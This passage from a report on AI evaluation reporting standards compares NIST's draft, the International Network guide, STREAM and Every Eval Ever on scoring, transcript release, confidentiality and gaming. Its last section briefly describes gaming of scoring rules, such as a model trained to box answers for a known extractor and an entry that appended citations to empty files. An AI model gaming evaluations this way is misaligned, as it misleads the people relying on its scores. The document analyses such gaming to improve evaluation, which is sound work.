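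McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues introduced STREAM in 2025 as a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish with new models. It first covered tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Every Eval Ever is a shared file format and public collection for evaluation results from many sources.

| Scheme | Extractors and graders | Unreadable answers | System around the model |
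|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Document the scoring settings | Consider publishing results for each question | Document the settings, for models and agents |
| International Network | Score all models the same way and check automatic scoring against people | Look for formatting errors in transcripts | Record the provider and whether safeguards were on |
| STREAM | Describe the scoring and validate automatic graders | Covered only by the description of scoring | State the model version, safeguards and methods used to get the best performance |
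| Every Eval Ever | Record the evaluation software and its settings | Visible when contributors include individual outputs | Record the model and how the evaluator ran it |

The International Network's guide says that scoring should always be the same for every model, and following it would prevent many of the unfair comparisons described earlier. It allows prompts and other generation settings to differ when the purpose is to measure the most each model can do. However, it has no rule on whether an unreadable answer counts as wrong, the choice behind some of the largest score changes in the cybersecurity audit. It also does not cover agents, although much of the software that changes scores now surrounds them.

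The International Network tells evaluators to keep their logs. This helps them find their own mistakes, but nobody else can re-score the outputs unless the logs are published. The NIST draft goes further. It suggests reporting results for individual questions and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University.

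The Princeton researchers want transcript release to be a precondition for evaluating the safety of agents. In a simulated customer service test, they found that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores did not show. They also recommend running each task several times (they used five runs) and publishing how much the results vary.

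Every Eval Ever provides a common format for results that are scattered across papers, leaderboards and company announcements. This makes it much easier to notice when two scores for the same model came from different settings. The format cannot recover settings that nobody wrote down, so records of older results will often lack the extractor or denominator rule.

Government institutes have taken up the NIST draft more visibly than developers have. The International Network, whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, built its guide on the draft. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that guide as the Network's first. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, describes its proposals as consistent with both the draft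 and the guide. This shows agreement about the guidance, which is weaker evidence of its use than published reports that follow it would be.

In November 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, so their results depend on the whole product and not only on how a program reads the AI's answers.

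### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

These checks take time and money, which small outside evaluators often have little of, and the International Network says it remains an open question which practices those evaluators should put first. Most of the expense is in generating outputs. Re-scoring 1,000 stored answers with a second pattern rule costs almost nothing, and reviewing 100 disputed answers by hand at a minute each takes less than two hours. Evaluators could do both for every published score and reserve repeated runs and full ablations for claims that a new model or training method is better.

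Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Raw outputs can reveal private test questions, which future models might train on. They can also contain dangerous biological information, customers' data or details of a company's safeguards. ISED notes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests, so their disclosure practices will differ.

A company can publish many of the most useful numbers without releasing any test questions or explaining how to get around its safeguards. These include its extraction rate, its score under two extractors and the four cells of the comparison above. It can also list right and wrong answers by question number, and say that a safeguard was on and how much it changed the score. Readers would still have to trust the company's counts, but an outside auditor who sees the raw outputs under a confidentiality agreement could check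 them.

Disclosed rules are also easier to exploit. A developer who knows that the extractor reads only boxed answers can train a model to use boxes, and the fact-checking entry that appended citations to empty files exploited a known scoring formula. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder but would also hide bad rules. Because the point adjustment procedure was public, Kim and colleagues could show that it rewarded random guesses.

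Evaluators would do better to publish the rules and hide the questions. NIST began a program along these lines in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it tests models on data developers have not seen, starting with large models that process images and text. Hidden questions prevent memorized answers, but a model trained to put its answers in boxes will still do so on questions it has never seen. To catch gains from formatting, the evaluator could score a sample of responses with an extractor that accepts other formats, or have people read the sample.
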